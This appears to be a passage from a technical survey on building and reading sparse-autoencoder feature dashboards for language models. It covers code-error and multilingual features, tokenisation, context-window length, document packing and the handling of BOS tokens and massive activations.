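The scores only weakly support that conclusion. If both features were scored on the same problems, the published precision and recall imply that 59 to 71 percent of the solutions were wrong. Always answering "wrong" would then score between 0.74 and 0.83, and always answering "correct" would score between 0.45 and 0.58. Both features' scores fall within these ranges. On a measure that doesn't depend on the share of wrong solutions, both features scored about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

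The formatting description can also be misleading because it is based on the tokens that the feature makes more likely, not on passages that activate it. Another feature in the study also looked like a formatting feature because it raised the probability of spaces, tabs and comments, but changing it affected whether solutions were correct. Strengthening it repaired 4 percent of the wrong solutions, some with real changes to the algorithm, and broke 15 percent of the correct ones. Removing its direction from the model's weights broke 84 percent of the correct solutions, compared with 19 percent for a control feature.

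Tahimic and Cheng also found that the feature they used to predict wrong code and the one they strengthened still worked in the chat version of Gemma 2, although the SAEs were trained only on the base model. Feature drift evidently doesn't affect every feature equally.

### An error feature in several programming languages

Templeton and colleagues show how to get past a biased list of examples. One of their Claude 3 Sonnet features fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python function. That single example fits several labels, so they wrote further tests:

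| Test | Did it fire? | Label ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Similar bugs in C and Scheme | yes | errors in Python |
| Typos in English prose | no | typos in general |
| Division by zero, or invalid input to a function | yes | misspelled names in code |

They concluded that the feature represents many kinds of errors in code, though probably not all, since other features may cover others.

English web text could have supported at most part of this label, because prose alone would have given the feature few or no examples. Even in the SAE's own dataset, which included code, the feature's top examples were unusual. Many were programs written to fail, including a function called "thisFunctionCrashes" and a call to "hahahaICrash". From these examples, a reader might label the feature "deliberate crashes in test code". Only the hand-written tests showed that the feature also activates on an ordinary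 mistake in a variable name.

Changing the feature's value further supported the label. When the team set it very high on correct code, Claude produced an error message for a bug that didn't exist. When they set it strongly negative on code with a bug, Claude predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

Another of their features fires on the names of functions that perform addition. It fires on "bar" if the program defines "bar" as adding two numbers, but not if "bar" multiplies them. It also fires when "bar" only calls another function that does the adding. In a list of short passages, its examples could look like random function names, because the definitions may lie outside the display window. Comparing pairs of programs that differ only in the definition makes the pattern obvious.

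Code can also contain examples of a concept that prose describes. Templeton and colleagues found features that activate both on code with security vulnerabilities and on abstract discussion of them. News articles would supply only the discussion, while source files would supply mostly the vulnerable code.

A code corpus should include more than one programming language for similar reasons, though the evidence comes from neurons and may not apply to SAE features. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B for neurons specific to C++, Java, Python, Go or JavaScript. Only 0.75 percent of neurons qualified, and switching them off had inconsistent effects on the matching languages. In a Llama 3.1 model, *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) found language-specific neurons for most languages but not for Java or C#, which closely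 resemble other languages. If features behave similarly, a Python-only corpus will make many general programming concepts, such as loops, look specific to Python.

### Features for one language and features for many

Human languages have clearer features of their own. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran 100 sentences in each of ten languages through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with public SAEs for each model. The sentences came from Flores-200, a collection of the same sentences in 200 languages, so differences between languages can't come from the topic.

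For each feature $s$ and language $L$, they calculated

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

where $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's average activation in language $L$ and $\gamma_s^L$ is the mean of its averages in the other nine. In most languages, one feature scored far above the rest. Removing the top two features for a language from the model's activations made the model much worse at predicting text in that language, with much less effect on the others.

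A feature can score high for a language without being specific to it. Suppose a feature has an average activation of 10 in French, 9 in Spanish and 0 in the other eight languages. Its score is $10 - 9/9 = 9$ for French and $9 - 10/9 \approx 7.9$ for Spanish, so it could rank near the top for both. This may explain why, in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features. A reader with only English and French text would probably label such a feature "French". Andrylie and colleagues' test avoids this mistake by rejecting features that also fire often in a second language.

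How strongly language features fire also depends on the surrounding text. When Deng and colleagues put French and Korean nouns at the end of Spanish sentences, the Spanish features fired more strongly on those nouns than when the nouns appeared alone, and the French and Korean features fired more weakly. The effect was larger for French than for Korean. In a corpus of mixed-language text, the top examples of a Spanish feature could therefore include non-Spanish words.

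Other features represent something many languages share. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that represent grammatical number, gender, tense and similar concepts in 23 languages. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, using 250 million tokens from the Pile, which is mostly English. For each concept and language, they trained a classifier on the model's activations and estimated which 32 features most influenced the classifier's answer.

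Up to half of these features were the same across languages, measured as the number shared divided by the total number of different features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of the Llama classifiers to 61 percent. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64 percent, so a small group of features accounted for most of the drop. An SAE trained mostly on English can evidently learn features that apply to many languages, and readers who display those features only on English text will miss this.

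Estimates of how much languages share vary widely because the studies measure different things. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) compares features for slang in three languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs, and varies the proportion of English in the model's training data.

| Source | What it compares | Overlap |
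|---|---|---|
| *A Universal Vibe?* | the 100 features most related to slang in each of three languages | 9 or 10 features in all three lists |
| Karne | all features active at the end of an English sentence and of a reworded Russian version | 0.39 on average, against 0.13 for unrelated sentences |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | the 32 most influential features for a grammatical concept | up to 0.5 |
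| *Tracing Multilingual Representations* | language features of other languages that English shares | 77–84% |

The lists of slang features for different languages overlap only slightly, but more than chance would produce. Lists made from shuffled data shared fewer than one feature on average, and never more than seven. About 210 features appeared in only one language's list, so an English corpus would show only part of how the model represents slang. For toxic language, *Qwen-Scope* finds the most overlap between related languages and in the middle layers.

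### The same language in another script

The alphabet matters as well as the language. At layer 53 of Gemma 3 27B, the features that Karne tested missed 25.6 percent of Serbian sentences in the Latin script and 34.6 percent of the same sentences in Cyrillic. The words and their order are the same in both scripts, so the difference can't come from the meaning. At layer 16 the two rates were almost equal.

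*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* reports a much stronger effect in Llama 3.2 1B. When the researchers converted text in languages such as Hindi and Chinese to the Latin alphabet, the language-specific features they found had an overlap mostly below 0.3 with those for the original script and close to zero with English features. Shuffling the words within each sentence had less effect, and the overlap often stayed above 0.7 for languages with a distinctive script. These features seem to depend more on characters and words than on grammar.

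Karne found an average overlap of 0.73 between the two Serbian scripts. This result may differ from the other study's because Karne counted all active features, including those for meaning, while the other study counted only features tied to a language. Serbian speakers also use both scripts in everyday writing, whereas machine-romanised Hindi may be rare in the model's training data. Script may therefore affect features for language identity more than features for meaning. A display corpus for Serbian or Hindi should still include each script that people use.

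### When a shared concept looks like an English word

In an English-only corpus, a concept and the English word for it usually appear together, so a reader can't tell which one a feature responds to. For example, all five of the top examples that Templeton and colleagues print for the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet contain the words "Golden Gate", so the label "the phrase 'Golden Gate'" would fit them as well as "the Golden Gate Bridge".

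The team then tried the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several other languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, after removing any English in brackets. The feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each sentence, so the English phrase can't be the whole explanation. Grammatical features can also be misread when the corpus contains only English. A feature for plural nouns may look like a feature for words that end in "s" until the corpus includes a language with different plural endings.

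Adding languages to the corpus doesn't remove the problem if the label still comes from the strongest examples. Andrylie and colleagues labelled their language-specific features automatically and tested the labels on further sentences. Predictions that a feature would fire were usually right (average precision was 0.85), but the labels missed about a third of the cases where the feature did fire (average recall was 0.64). The researchers think recall was low because the strongest examples often come from only one or a few languages. One Turkish feature, for instance, also responds to verb endings in Romance languages.

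The labels can also be far too narrow. The study describes Korean features for King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, and a Thai feature for the word "Thailand". But all of these features fire in nearly every example in their language, so the Korean ones can't respond only to those topics. Their labels probably describe the sentences where they fire most strongly, while the features respond to something much more common in Korean text.

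Multilingual test collections have their own bias. Flores consists of translations of English sentences from news, travel and educational sites, so its Korean text covers subjects chosen by English writers and may read differently from text written in Korean. Translations are very useful for comparing languages because the meaning stays the same, but they are a poor source of concepts that people mostly discuss in their own language. Text originally written in each language includes more of those concepts, but it mixes differences in topic with differences in language.

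### How tokenisation changes firing rates

A firing rate counts tokens, and the same sentence can have very different numbers of tokens in different languages. Suppose an English sentence has 20 tokens, including one for "bridge", and a bridge feature fires on that token. The translation has 50 tokens, four of them for the word "bridge". The feature responds to the bridge once in each sentence, but its firing rate depends on how the model handles the pieces:

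| Sentence | Active tokens | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1 of 20 | 5% |
| Translation, fires only on the last piece | 1 of 50 | 2% |
| Translation, fires on all four pieces | 4 of 50 | 8% |

The feature could therefore seem less than half as common in the second language, or more than one and a half times as common, even though it responds to the same thing. The share of sentences that activate it is 100 percent in all three cases. Comparing these shares is fairer for a feature that responds to a subject, as long as the sentences are translations of one another. For a feature that responds to pieces of words or to spelling, the firing rate per token may be more informative.

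Tokenisation doesn't explain every difference between languages. Karne found almost no correlation between the overlap of the two Serbian scripts and the difference in their token counts. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between original and romanised text also stayed low after the early layers, where different tokens would matter most. If a feature still looks weaker in one language when activations are counted by sentence, it probably does respond less to that language.

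## How does the length of the context change the examples?

When a tokeniser splits words into more pieces, each context window also holds less text. At the sentence lengths in the bridge example, a 256-token window holds about 13 sentences in English but only five in translation. This matters for any feature that depends on earlier sentences, because the model can't use text outside the window.

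A longer display window can't make up for a context window that is too short, because it changes only what the reader sees. Suppose a feature fires on "it" when the word refers to a bridge, and a news report names the bridge 200 tokens before the pronoun:

| Text the model reads before "it" | Display window | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | any length | no example, because the feature doesn't fire |
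| 1,000 tokens | 32 tokens | "it" with a high activation value, and no bridge |
| 1,000 tokens | 512 tokens around "it" | the pronoun and the bridge |

With the settings in the middle row, a reader would probably label the feature "the pronoun 'it'".

### Why some features can't fire in a short window

Suppose two reports share their last 128 tokens, but earlier, one names a bridge and the other a tunnel. If the context window contains only the shared tokens, the model gets the same input both times and produces the same activation vectors, so no feature can activate differently for the bridge and the tunnel. Similarly, a feature that fires on the second mention of a name depends on the first mention being inside the window.

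The effect of context length is less clear-cut for genre features. A feature for court judgments can still fire in a short window that contains legal phrases. But it may not fire on a plain account of a car accident if only the document's heading identified it as a judgment and the window leaves that heading out.

If a researcher cuts long documents into windows of $W$ tokens at arbitrary points, the share of tokens with at least $d$ earlier tokens in their window is

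$$1 - \frac{d}{W}$$

for $d$ up to $W$. For a cue 200 tokens back, the share is zero with 128-token windows, 22 percent with 256 and 80 percent with 1,024. A feature that needs this cue would therefore fire more than three times as often in the longest windows as in the 256-token ones. This may be part of the reason why fewer of the Gemma 2 features were inactive when Paulo and colleagues lengthened their windows.

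### Running an SAE past its training length

Longer windows help only if the SAE still works on the resulting vectors. He et al. tested this with two SAEs they had trained on 1,024-token sequences for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. They took the 166 documents with more than 8,192 tokens from L-Eval, a benchmark for long-context models, and cut each to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12 percent higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. The error levelled off towards the end of the window.

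Those changes are small for a window eight times the training length. A rise in L0 from 50 to 55 means the average feature fires 10 percent more often. L-Eval isn't part of the training corpus, so the test changed the text as well as the length, and some of the increase may come from the documents. The first 1,024 tokens of the same documents would be a better baseline than the training data.

A 2024 test on GPT-2 small had a much worse result. It ran public SAEs trained on 128-token sequences from OpenWebText on 100,000 tokens of the same corpus, in windows of 1,024 tokens, again eight times the training length. L0 and the reconstruction error looked normal up to position 128, then both rose steeply, so the SAEs were neither sparse nor accurate. The early layers were worst, while the last layer stayed normal until about position 200. Since the text came from the training corpus, unfamiliar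 subject matter can't explain the failure.

The same researchers tested GPT-2 small on long fill-in-the-blank questions from children's books. The model answered 41.9 percent correctly on its own, but almost none when they replaced an early layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. When they did this at a later layer, the model kept about two-thirds of its accuracy.

One likely reason the models differ is how they represent position. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, and an SAE trained on 128-token sequences has had no training on the vectors for later positions. The GPT-2 researchers thought this could explain most of the error before the first layer, where the SAE's input contains only token and position vectors, but doubted that it explained the error in later layers. Llama 3.1 handles position inside its attention calculation and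 adds no such vector. The Llama SAEs were also trained on much longer sequences. They came from the middle of the model, so the test doesn't show whether SAEs for Llama's early layers do equally well.

A researcher who lengthens the context window on GPT-2 small to find long-range features may find mostly errors. Features could look dense past position 128 only because the SAE no longer works properly there. Plotting L0 and reconstruction error against position would show where this starts.

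A more general reason for the decline is that later tokens carry more information about the text before them. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found this in *Priors in Time* for two language models on text from the Pile. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activation vectors at each position, which is roughly the number of independent ways the vectors vary. It rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics don't depend on position.

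They also tried to rebuild each token's activation vector from the vectors of the tokens before it. The previous 500 tokens explained up to 80 percent of its variance. Part of this is because any 500 vectors span a sizeable part of the activation space, but the result suggests that much of a late token's vector reflects the earlier text.

Standard SAEs do not adjust for a token's position in the text. Lubana and colleagues point out that the SAE training objective treats every token separately and assumes that about the same number of features is enough at every position. If a late token needs more features than the SAE allows, very similar vectors can end up with different sets of active features. On a dashboard, a feature might then turn on and off through a long passage about one subject, and a reader could mistake the gaps for a change in meaning.

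### Features that build up over a document

Some newer SAEs handle long texts by carrying information from one token to the next. Luo and colleagues designed one in which each feature has a persistence coefficient $\lambda_i$, learned in training, and a stored value $h_i$:

$$h_i(t) = \lambda_i\,h_i(t-1) + (1-\lambda_i)\,a_i(t)$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the ordinary activation at token $t$, and $h_i$ starts at zero in each window. The feature follows the current token when $\lambda_i$ is near zero and averages over a long stretch of text when $\lambda_i$ is near one. Most features were fast. The slowest 1 percent carried information about the wider context, and a simple classifier that used them predicted the current subject almost as well as one that used features chosen with subject labels.

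For a slow feature, the length of the window changes the displayed value directly. If $a_i$ stays at a constant value $a$ from the first token, then after $n$ tokens

$$h_i = (1 - \lambda_i^{\,n})\,a$$

For a feature with $a = 10$ and $\lambda_i = 0.99$, the stored value is 2.8 after 32 tokens and 9.2 after 256. With $\lambda_i = 0.999$, the highest value the design allows, it is 2.3 after 256 tokens and 6.4 after 1,024. The strongest examples of such a feature will tend to come from late in the window, even if the text is equally relevant throughout. A dashboard should show $a_i$ next to $h_i$, because a token can have a high stored value long after the words that caused it.

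Long windows matter more for reasoning models, which write out a chain of intermediate steps before answering. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's chains are often thousands of tokens long. If a researcher cuts a 4,000-token chain into 256-token windows, about 15 of the 16 windows start in the middle of the reasoning and don't include the question. A feature for checking an answer against the original question may not activate in those windows.

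Short passages also make it hard to distinguish a feature for a reasoning step from a feature for the words that usually go with it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) raises this objection to earlier work that selected features because they fired on reasoning text. If a feature fires on "wait", a 32-token passage will show the word but may not show the mistake the model is about to correct. It would help to compare "wait" in a chain of reasoning with "wait" in a story about a bus stop, using a context window long enough to include the mistake.

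SAEs can also be trained on whole sentences. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) averaged the activation vectors within each sentence of a reasoning trace and trained SAEs on the averages. The data contained 430,122 sentences from 12,102 exam-style questions, and each sentence could have only three active features. The examples are then complete sentences, which suits a feature for a type of reasoning step. But averaging weakens anything confined to one token. In a 20-token sentence, a single token's contribution shrinks to a twentieth. These SAEs also have their own dictionaries, so they can't show what a feature of an ordinary SAE does over a long text.

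### What a short display window hides

The length of the passages shown to the labelling model seems to matter much less. Paulo and colleagues varied it slightly from their usual 32 tokens and found no significant change in the label scores. To show enough text to cover long-range features, they would have had to use fewer examples or pay for a more powerful labelling model.

Even a cue less than 32 tokens away may be missing, since the active token can be anywhere in the passage. If all positions are equally likely, a cue $d$ tokens back appears in $(32-d)/32$ of the passages, which is 75 percent for a cue eight tokens back and 25 percent for one 24 tokens back. Placing the active token near the end would show more of the earlier text without lengthening the passage, but less of the text that follows.

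Labels can fail completely on long-range features with little effect on the average score. Suppose 5 percent of features are long-range, and a longer display window raises their label scores from 0.5 to 0.7. The average over all features would rise by only 0.01. The median, which Paulo and colleagues report, wouldn't change if it was 0.74, because the improved labels would still score below it. A test of about 500 features would include only about 25 long-range ones. The result is good evidence that a small change in display length doesn't matter for a typical feature, but it provides little evidence about the features most likely to need more text.

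The scoring method can also hide the problem. If the scoring model also reads 32-token passages, a correct label such as "pronouns that refer to a bridge named earlier" may score badly because the bridge's name falls outside the passage. An incomplete label may also score well. For example, if a feature fires on "bank" only in documents about rivers, the label "the word 'bank'" would still separate its passages from random ones almost perfectly, since few random passages contain the word.

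Paulo and colleagues note that random inactive passages can't show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a particular context, because the word is unlikely to appear in them. A better test would include passages about money that contain "bank". For a long-range feature, the best comparison would put the same final 32 tokens after two different openings and show the scoring model the openings as well.

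### How position affects activation values

The length of the context window also determines which positions a dashboard covers. In GPT-2, the same word starts with a different activation vector at position 10 than at position 900, before the model has used any surrounding text. Some of this positional information remains in later layers. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes one part of GPT-2 small's activation space that seems to encode approximate position, such as "around 117", and another that encodes a passage's topic, such as software licensing.

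*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* averaged SAE feature activations in the same model at each position of a 1,024-token window. Excluding the first token, which behaves unusually, the average rose and fell about twice across the window, and about four times in layers 1 to 3.

With two waves in 1,024 tokens, each wave is about 512 tokens long. A dashboard built from 128-token prompts would cover only the first quarter of a wave, or half of one in layers 1 to 3. If a feature follows this pattern strongly, its top examples from 1,024-token windows could cluster near the peaks, while those from 128-token windows would come from wherever the activation was highest in the first 128 positions.

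The waves disappeared when the author set the position vectors to zero or shuffled them, which suggests that position causes them. However, both changes also made the model worse at predicting text. The author also hadn't trained the SAEs on full-length sequences, so the pattern may partly reflect how the SAEs behave past their training length. The averages cover many features, so they don't show whether a few features cause the waves or many contribute a little. The author suggests that the early layers contain a separate set of position features but calls the idea speculative.

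*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that position can be easy to read from the output of GPT-2's attention heads, the parts that copy information between tokens, even though it contributes little to the variation in that output. So for most features, position may shift the activation values only slightly. Recording the position of each example makes it easy to check how position affects a given feature. If a feature's top 20 examples all come from positions 480 to 520 but share no subject, position is the most likely explanation.

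### Truncating, splitting and packing documents

Documents rarely have exactly the length of a context window. Researchers usually fit them in by one of three methods:

| Method | How it works | Likely effect on the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Truncating | keeps the start of each document and discards the rest | too many titles, introductions and licence headers; no late passages |
| Splitting | cuts each document into consecutive windows | covers whole documents, but most windows of a long document start without its earlier text |
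| Packing | joins several documents and cuts the result into equal windows | wastes no space, but the model may read unrelated text before a passage |

Truncation also makes position and content hard to separate, because position 5 is always near the start of a document. A feature for newspaper bylines would look like a feature for early positions. Splitting documents into windows weakens this link, since a window can start anywhere in a document.

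Packing affects short texts most. If every document has 300 tokens and each 2,048-token window starts with a new document, only the first document in the window, about 15 percent of the tokens, has no unrelated text before it. Unless the researcher blocks attention between documents, the model can attend to all of that unrelated text, so a recipe that follows a court judgment may have different activation vectors from the same recipe on its own.

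In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that this leakage harms SAE training for chat models. When the model processes a packed window, it attends at least slightly to every earlier token, related or not. The unrelated tokens alter the activation vectors and add noise to the gradients, which are used to adjust the SAE during training. The researchers suspect that this noise is less harmful for base models, where it may even help an SAE learn broad patterns. In conversations, a reply depends closely on one particular request, so unrelated text is more likely to interfere.

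Their alternative, FAST, runs each conversation through the model separately, in the model's own chat format. They compared it with two packed versions, using about 41 million training tokens each time. GPT-4o then rated features from 1 to 5 for how clear a pattern their five strongest examples showed. The table gives those ratings for Llama 3.2 3B and the reconstruction error on special tokens, such as those that mark the turns of a conversation, for one SAE on Qwen2.5 7B:

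| Training text | Packed into 2,048-token windows? | Features rated 4 or 5 | Special-token error compared with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | yes | 7.0% | about 23 times as high |
| Conversations | yes | 10.2% | about 1.8 times as high |
| Conversations (FAST) | no | 21.1% | 1 |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because they use the same conversations, and there FAST still doubles the share of highly rated features. But most of the large gap in special-token error comes from replacing the Pile with conversations, rather than from keeping the conversations separate.

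FAST also allowed sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, so Li and colleagues checked whether length explained its advantage. On Llama 3.1 8B, a version of FAST limited to 2,048 tokens had about 35 percent less reconstruction error than the packed version, and about a sixth of its error on special tokens. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens reduced the overall error by only another 9 percent, probably because 96.6 percent of the conversations already fitted into 2,048 tokens.

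In another experiment, they put 512 tokens of unrelated text before each conversation and left the rest of FAST unchanged. The gradients became noisier over the first 100 training steps. This result supports their explanation more directly, but the experiment covers only the start of training and doesn't measure whether the finished features were worse.

The evaluation may also favour FAST, because the researchers measured reconstruction on separate conversations. FAST had trained on text in that form, while the other SAEs had trained on packed windows. Testing all three on packed text as well would show how much of the gap comes from this mismatch. Although Li and colleagues count Llama Scope among the projects that pack their training text, He and colleagues describe truncating each document to 1,024 tokens.

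All of these comparisons are between SAEs that were trained differently and have their own dictionaries, so they don't measure how packing changes the examples of one fixed feature. To find out, a researcher could run the same passage through the model twice, once alone and once after 512 tokens of unrelated text, and compare the feature's values at the same tokens. Features tied to a single word should barely change, but those that track a document's subject may change more, since Luo and colleagues found that the signal from such features fades faster in text spliced from different documents.

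For display, a researcher can pack documents together for speed and still avoid the leak by blocking attention between them. In GPT-2, the position count should also restart with each document, or a short recipe at the end of a window will get the position vectors that the last paragraph of a long article would get. The display window should stop at the same boundaries, or a reader may see the end of a court judgment next to the start of the recipe and look for a connection that the model could not have used.

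## How should the first token and other special tokens be handled?

In many models, every context window starts with the same beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which doesn't represent any text. Its activation vector is identical in every window and often has a much larger norm than an ordinary token's. The BOS token can therefore fill a feature's list of top examples without showing what the feature means.

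### Attention sinks and massive activations

At each token, an attention head divides its attention between that token and the earlier ones, and the shares must add up to one. When none of them is relevant, most of the attention goes to a token that contributes almost nothing, called an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. The head copies so little from BOS that the current token's vector barely changes.

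Sinks often occur with massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these values in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early layers, which write them at a few tokens. Each later layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the values persist until layers near the end cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, they appear in the second of 32 layers and disappear in the second to last, so an SAE on almost any middle layer receives them.

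Massive activations occur most reliably at the first position. When each vocabulary item was placed there in seven models, at least 98 percent of the items in each model produced massive activations, but the same items rarely did so at later positions. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early layers apply the same fixed operation to it whatever text follows. Full stops and newlines sometimes attend mostly to themselves, and they can then develop massive activations too.

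Attention sinks can exist without massive activations. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation step, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while their sink measure fell only from 46.0 to 44.7 percent. An SAE takes activation vectors as input, not attention weights, so the massive activations matter for collecting examples rather than the sinks themselves.

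### Why BOS fills the list of top examples

In a causal language model, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. BOS has nothing before it. If $g$ stands for all the layers up to the SAE, then in every window

$$x(0) = g(\text{BOS}) \quad\text{and}\quad a_i(0) = c_i$$

where $c_i$ is a constant for feature $i$. If $c_i$ is positive, the feature fires on the first token of every window with the same value, apart from rounding. If $c_i$ is also higher than the feature's value at any other token, all of its top 20 examples will be BOS, followed by 20 unrelated passages.

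A reader might dismiss such a feature as noise, or might find an accidental pattern in the passages, as the annotators in the BERT study sometimes did with randomly chosen samples.

The number of BOS tokens depends on how the researcher cuts the text. With windows of $W$ tokens, a feature that fires only on BOS has a firing rate of $1/W$:

| Context window | BOS tokens in 10 million | Firing rate of a BOS-only feature |
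|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | about 78,000 | 0.78% |
| 256 tokens | about 39,000 | 0.39% |
| 1,024 tokens | about 9,800 | 0.10% |

Lengthening the windows from 256 tokens to 1,024 cuts the firing rate to a quarter, although the feature responds to exactly the same thing.

Sampling from the whole activation range doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a feature has a value of 900 on BOS and at most 12 on any other token. With ten equal buckets between zero and the maximum, every ordinary example falls in the lowest bucket, the top bucket contains only BOS, and the other eight are empty. Random sampling from the active tokens does little better. If the feature fires on 5,000 ordinary tokens in 10 million, BOS makes up 89 percent of its active tokens with 256-token windows and 66 percent with 1,024-token windows.

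### Three separate decisions

An instruction to "drop BOS" could mean removing the token from the model's input, leaving its activations out of SAE training, or leaving them out of the display. In the best-documented releases, the model receives BOS as input but the SAE isn't trained on its activations. For Llama Scope, He et al. put a begin token before every document, then excluded the activations of begin and end tokens from training. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the paper on the first set of Gemma 2 SAEs, reports excluding BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens.

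Paulo and colleagues started each 256-token window with BOS. For Gemma, they discarded the BOS activations before writing labels, because someone had told them privately that the SAEs weren't trained on BOS. Anyone who builds a display needs to know whether the SAE was trained on BOS, since its values there mean little if it wasn't.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how badly an SAE can fail on such tokens. They trained some GPT-2 SAEs on all tokens and others only on tokens without extremely long vectors. On ordinary tokens, both kinds left about 9 percent of the variance unexplained. On all tokens together, the SAEs trained on all tokens left 0.4 percent unexplained, while the others had a squared error 3.5 times the variance, which is worse than always predicting the average vector.

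If an SAE was trained on BOS, some of its features may exist mainly to reconstruct BOS, and they will look dead if the display leaves BOS out. BOS has the same vector in every window, so a single pass through the model gives $c_i$ for every feature. A dashboard can print this value separately and keep BOS out of the examples and the firing rate.

### Leaving BOS out of the input

The effect of running a model without BOS depends on the model. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how many attention heads give the first position more than 30 percent of their attention, with and without BOS. They used passages of up to 64 tokens from an educational web corpus.

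| Model | Heads with BOS | Heads without BOS | Without BOS, third layer onward | Loss with BOS | Loss without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.7% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.3% | 79.5% | 90.9% | 3.22 | 3.32 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.44 | 2.39 |

Without BOS, the Llama models form a new sink within two layers on whatever word comes first. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors of different first words also come to point in almost the same direction. Removing BOS therefore only moves the repetitive examples to a random word, which a reader is more likely to mistake for evidence.

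In Mistral, the sink almost disappears, and the model predicts the text slightly better. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's sliding attention window, which prevents later tokens in a long text from attending to the first one. By their account, the model never learned to build a sink from position alone and relies on the BOS token instead.

Other models may break down without BOS. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports on small models, of about 120 million parameters, trained with BOS always as the first token. Without it, the attention sink vanished and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell to less than 1 percent of its previous value. The dashboard would still show activation examples, but they would come from a model that could hardly predict text.

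The safest choice is to use the format the model was trained on, which includes a BOS token for Llama and Mistral models but not for Qwen and Pythia models.

A script can also add BOS twice, once directly and once through the tokeniser. The mistake is easy to miss because a second BOS raised the loss of Llama 3.1 8B only from 2.66 to 2.68. In models like Llama, where position affects only the attention weights, the second BOS has the same vector as the first because it attends only to BOS tokens. Masking only the first position would therefore leave the same BOS examples at the second.

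### Why masking the first position isn't always enough

Delisle and Tan measured how far a single direction dominates the activation vectors. For each model, they took the direction in which the vectors vary most, known as the first principal component, and calculated its share of the total variance. They then repeated the calculation without the first position and without any special tokens. These are the results for middle layers, on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens:

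| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Without special tokens either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no BOS added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, no BOS added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Masking the first position works for GPT-2 and for Llama with BOS, where the share drops from 97 to 3 percent. In Qwen2.5 7B it makes almost no difference.

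A few missed tokens are enough to cause this, because variance depends on squared length. If one token in 200 has a vector 200 times as long as the others, its squared length is $200^2 = 40{,}000$ times theirs, which is more than 99 percent of the total across all 200 tokens.

The number of very long vectors also suggests that some lie beyond the first position. They made up 1.4 percent of tokens in GPT-2, 1.9 percent in Qwen2.5 7B and 2.9 percent in Pythia 1.4B. The passages in the table averaged just under 80 tokens, so about 1.3 percent of their tokens were first tokens. If the passages used for the count were about as long, first tokens account for nearly all the long vectors in GPT-2 but not in the other two models. Full stops and newlines are likely candidates for the rest, given what Sun, Canziani and colleagues found, but Delisle and Tan don't list the tokens.

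The Llama rows give another reason to keep BOS. With BOS, almost all of the problem occurs at one known position. Without it, the dominant direction still accounts for 91 percent of the variance after masking, so massive activations must also occur at later tokens. Leaving out BOS does remove most of the dominant direction in Gemma 2 2B, but the model then has to process text without its usual first token.

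Gemma's drop from 66.7 to 14.9 percent probably comes from padding. Programs process passages in batches and pad the shorter ones, sometimes at the start. The first position then holds a padding token and BOS comes later, so a mask on position zero misses it. Delisle and Tan's test with a 512-token limit fits this explanation, since dropping the first position changed nothing, while dropping special tokens cut the share from 71 to 12 percent.

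### Features that exist mainly to reconstruct BOS

In Llama 3.1 8B, Delisle and Tan found 62 features that reconstruct the dominant direction and fire almost only on the BOS token. When they retrained the SAE from a different random starting point, only 3 percent of these features had a close match in the new dictionary.

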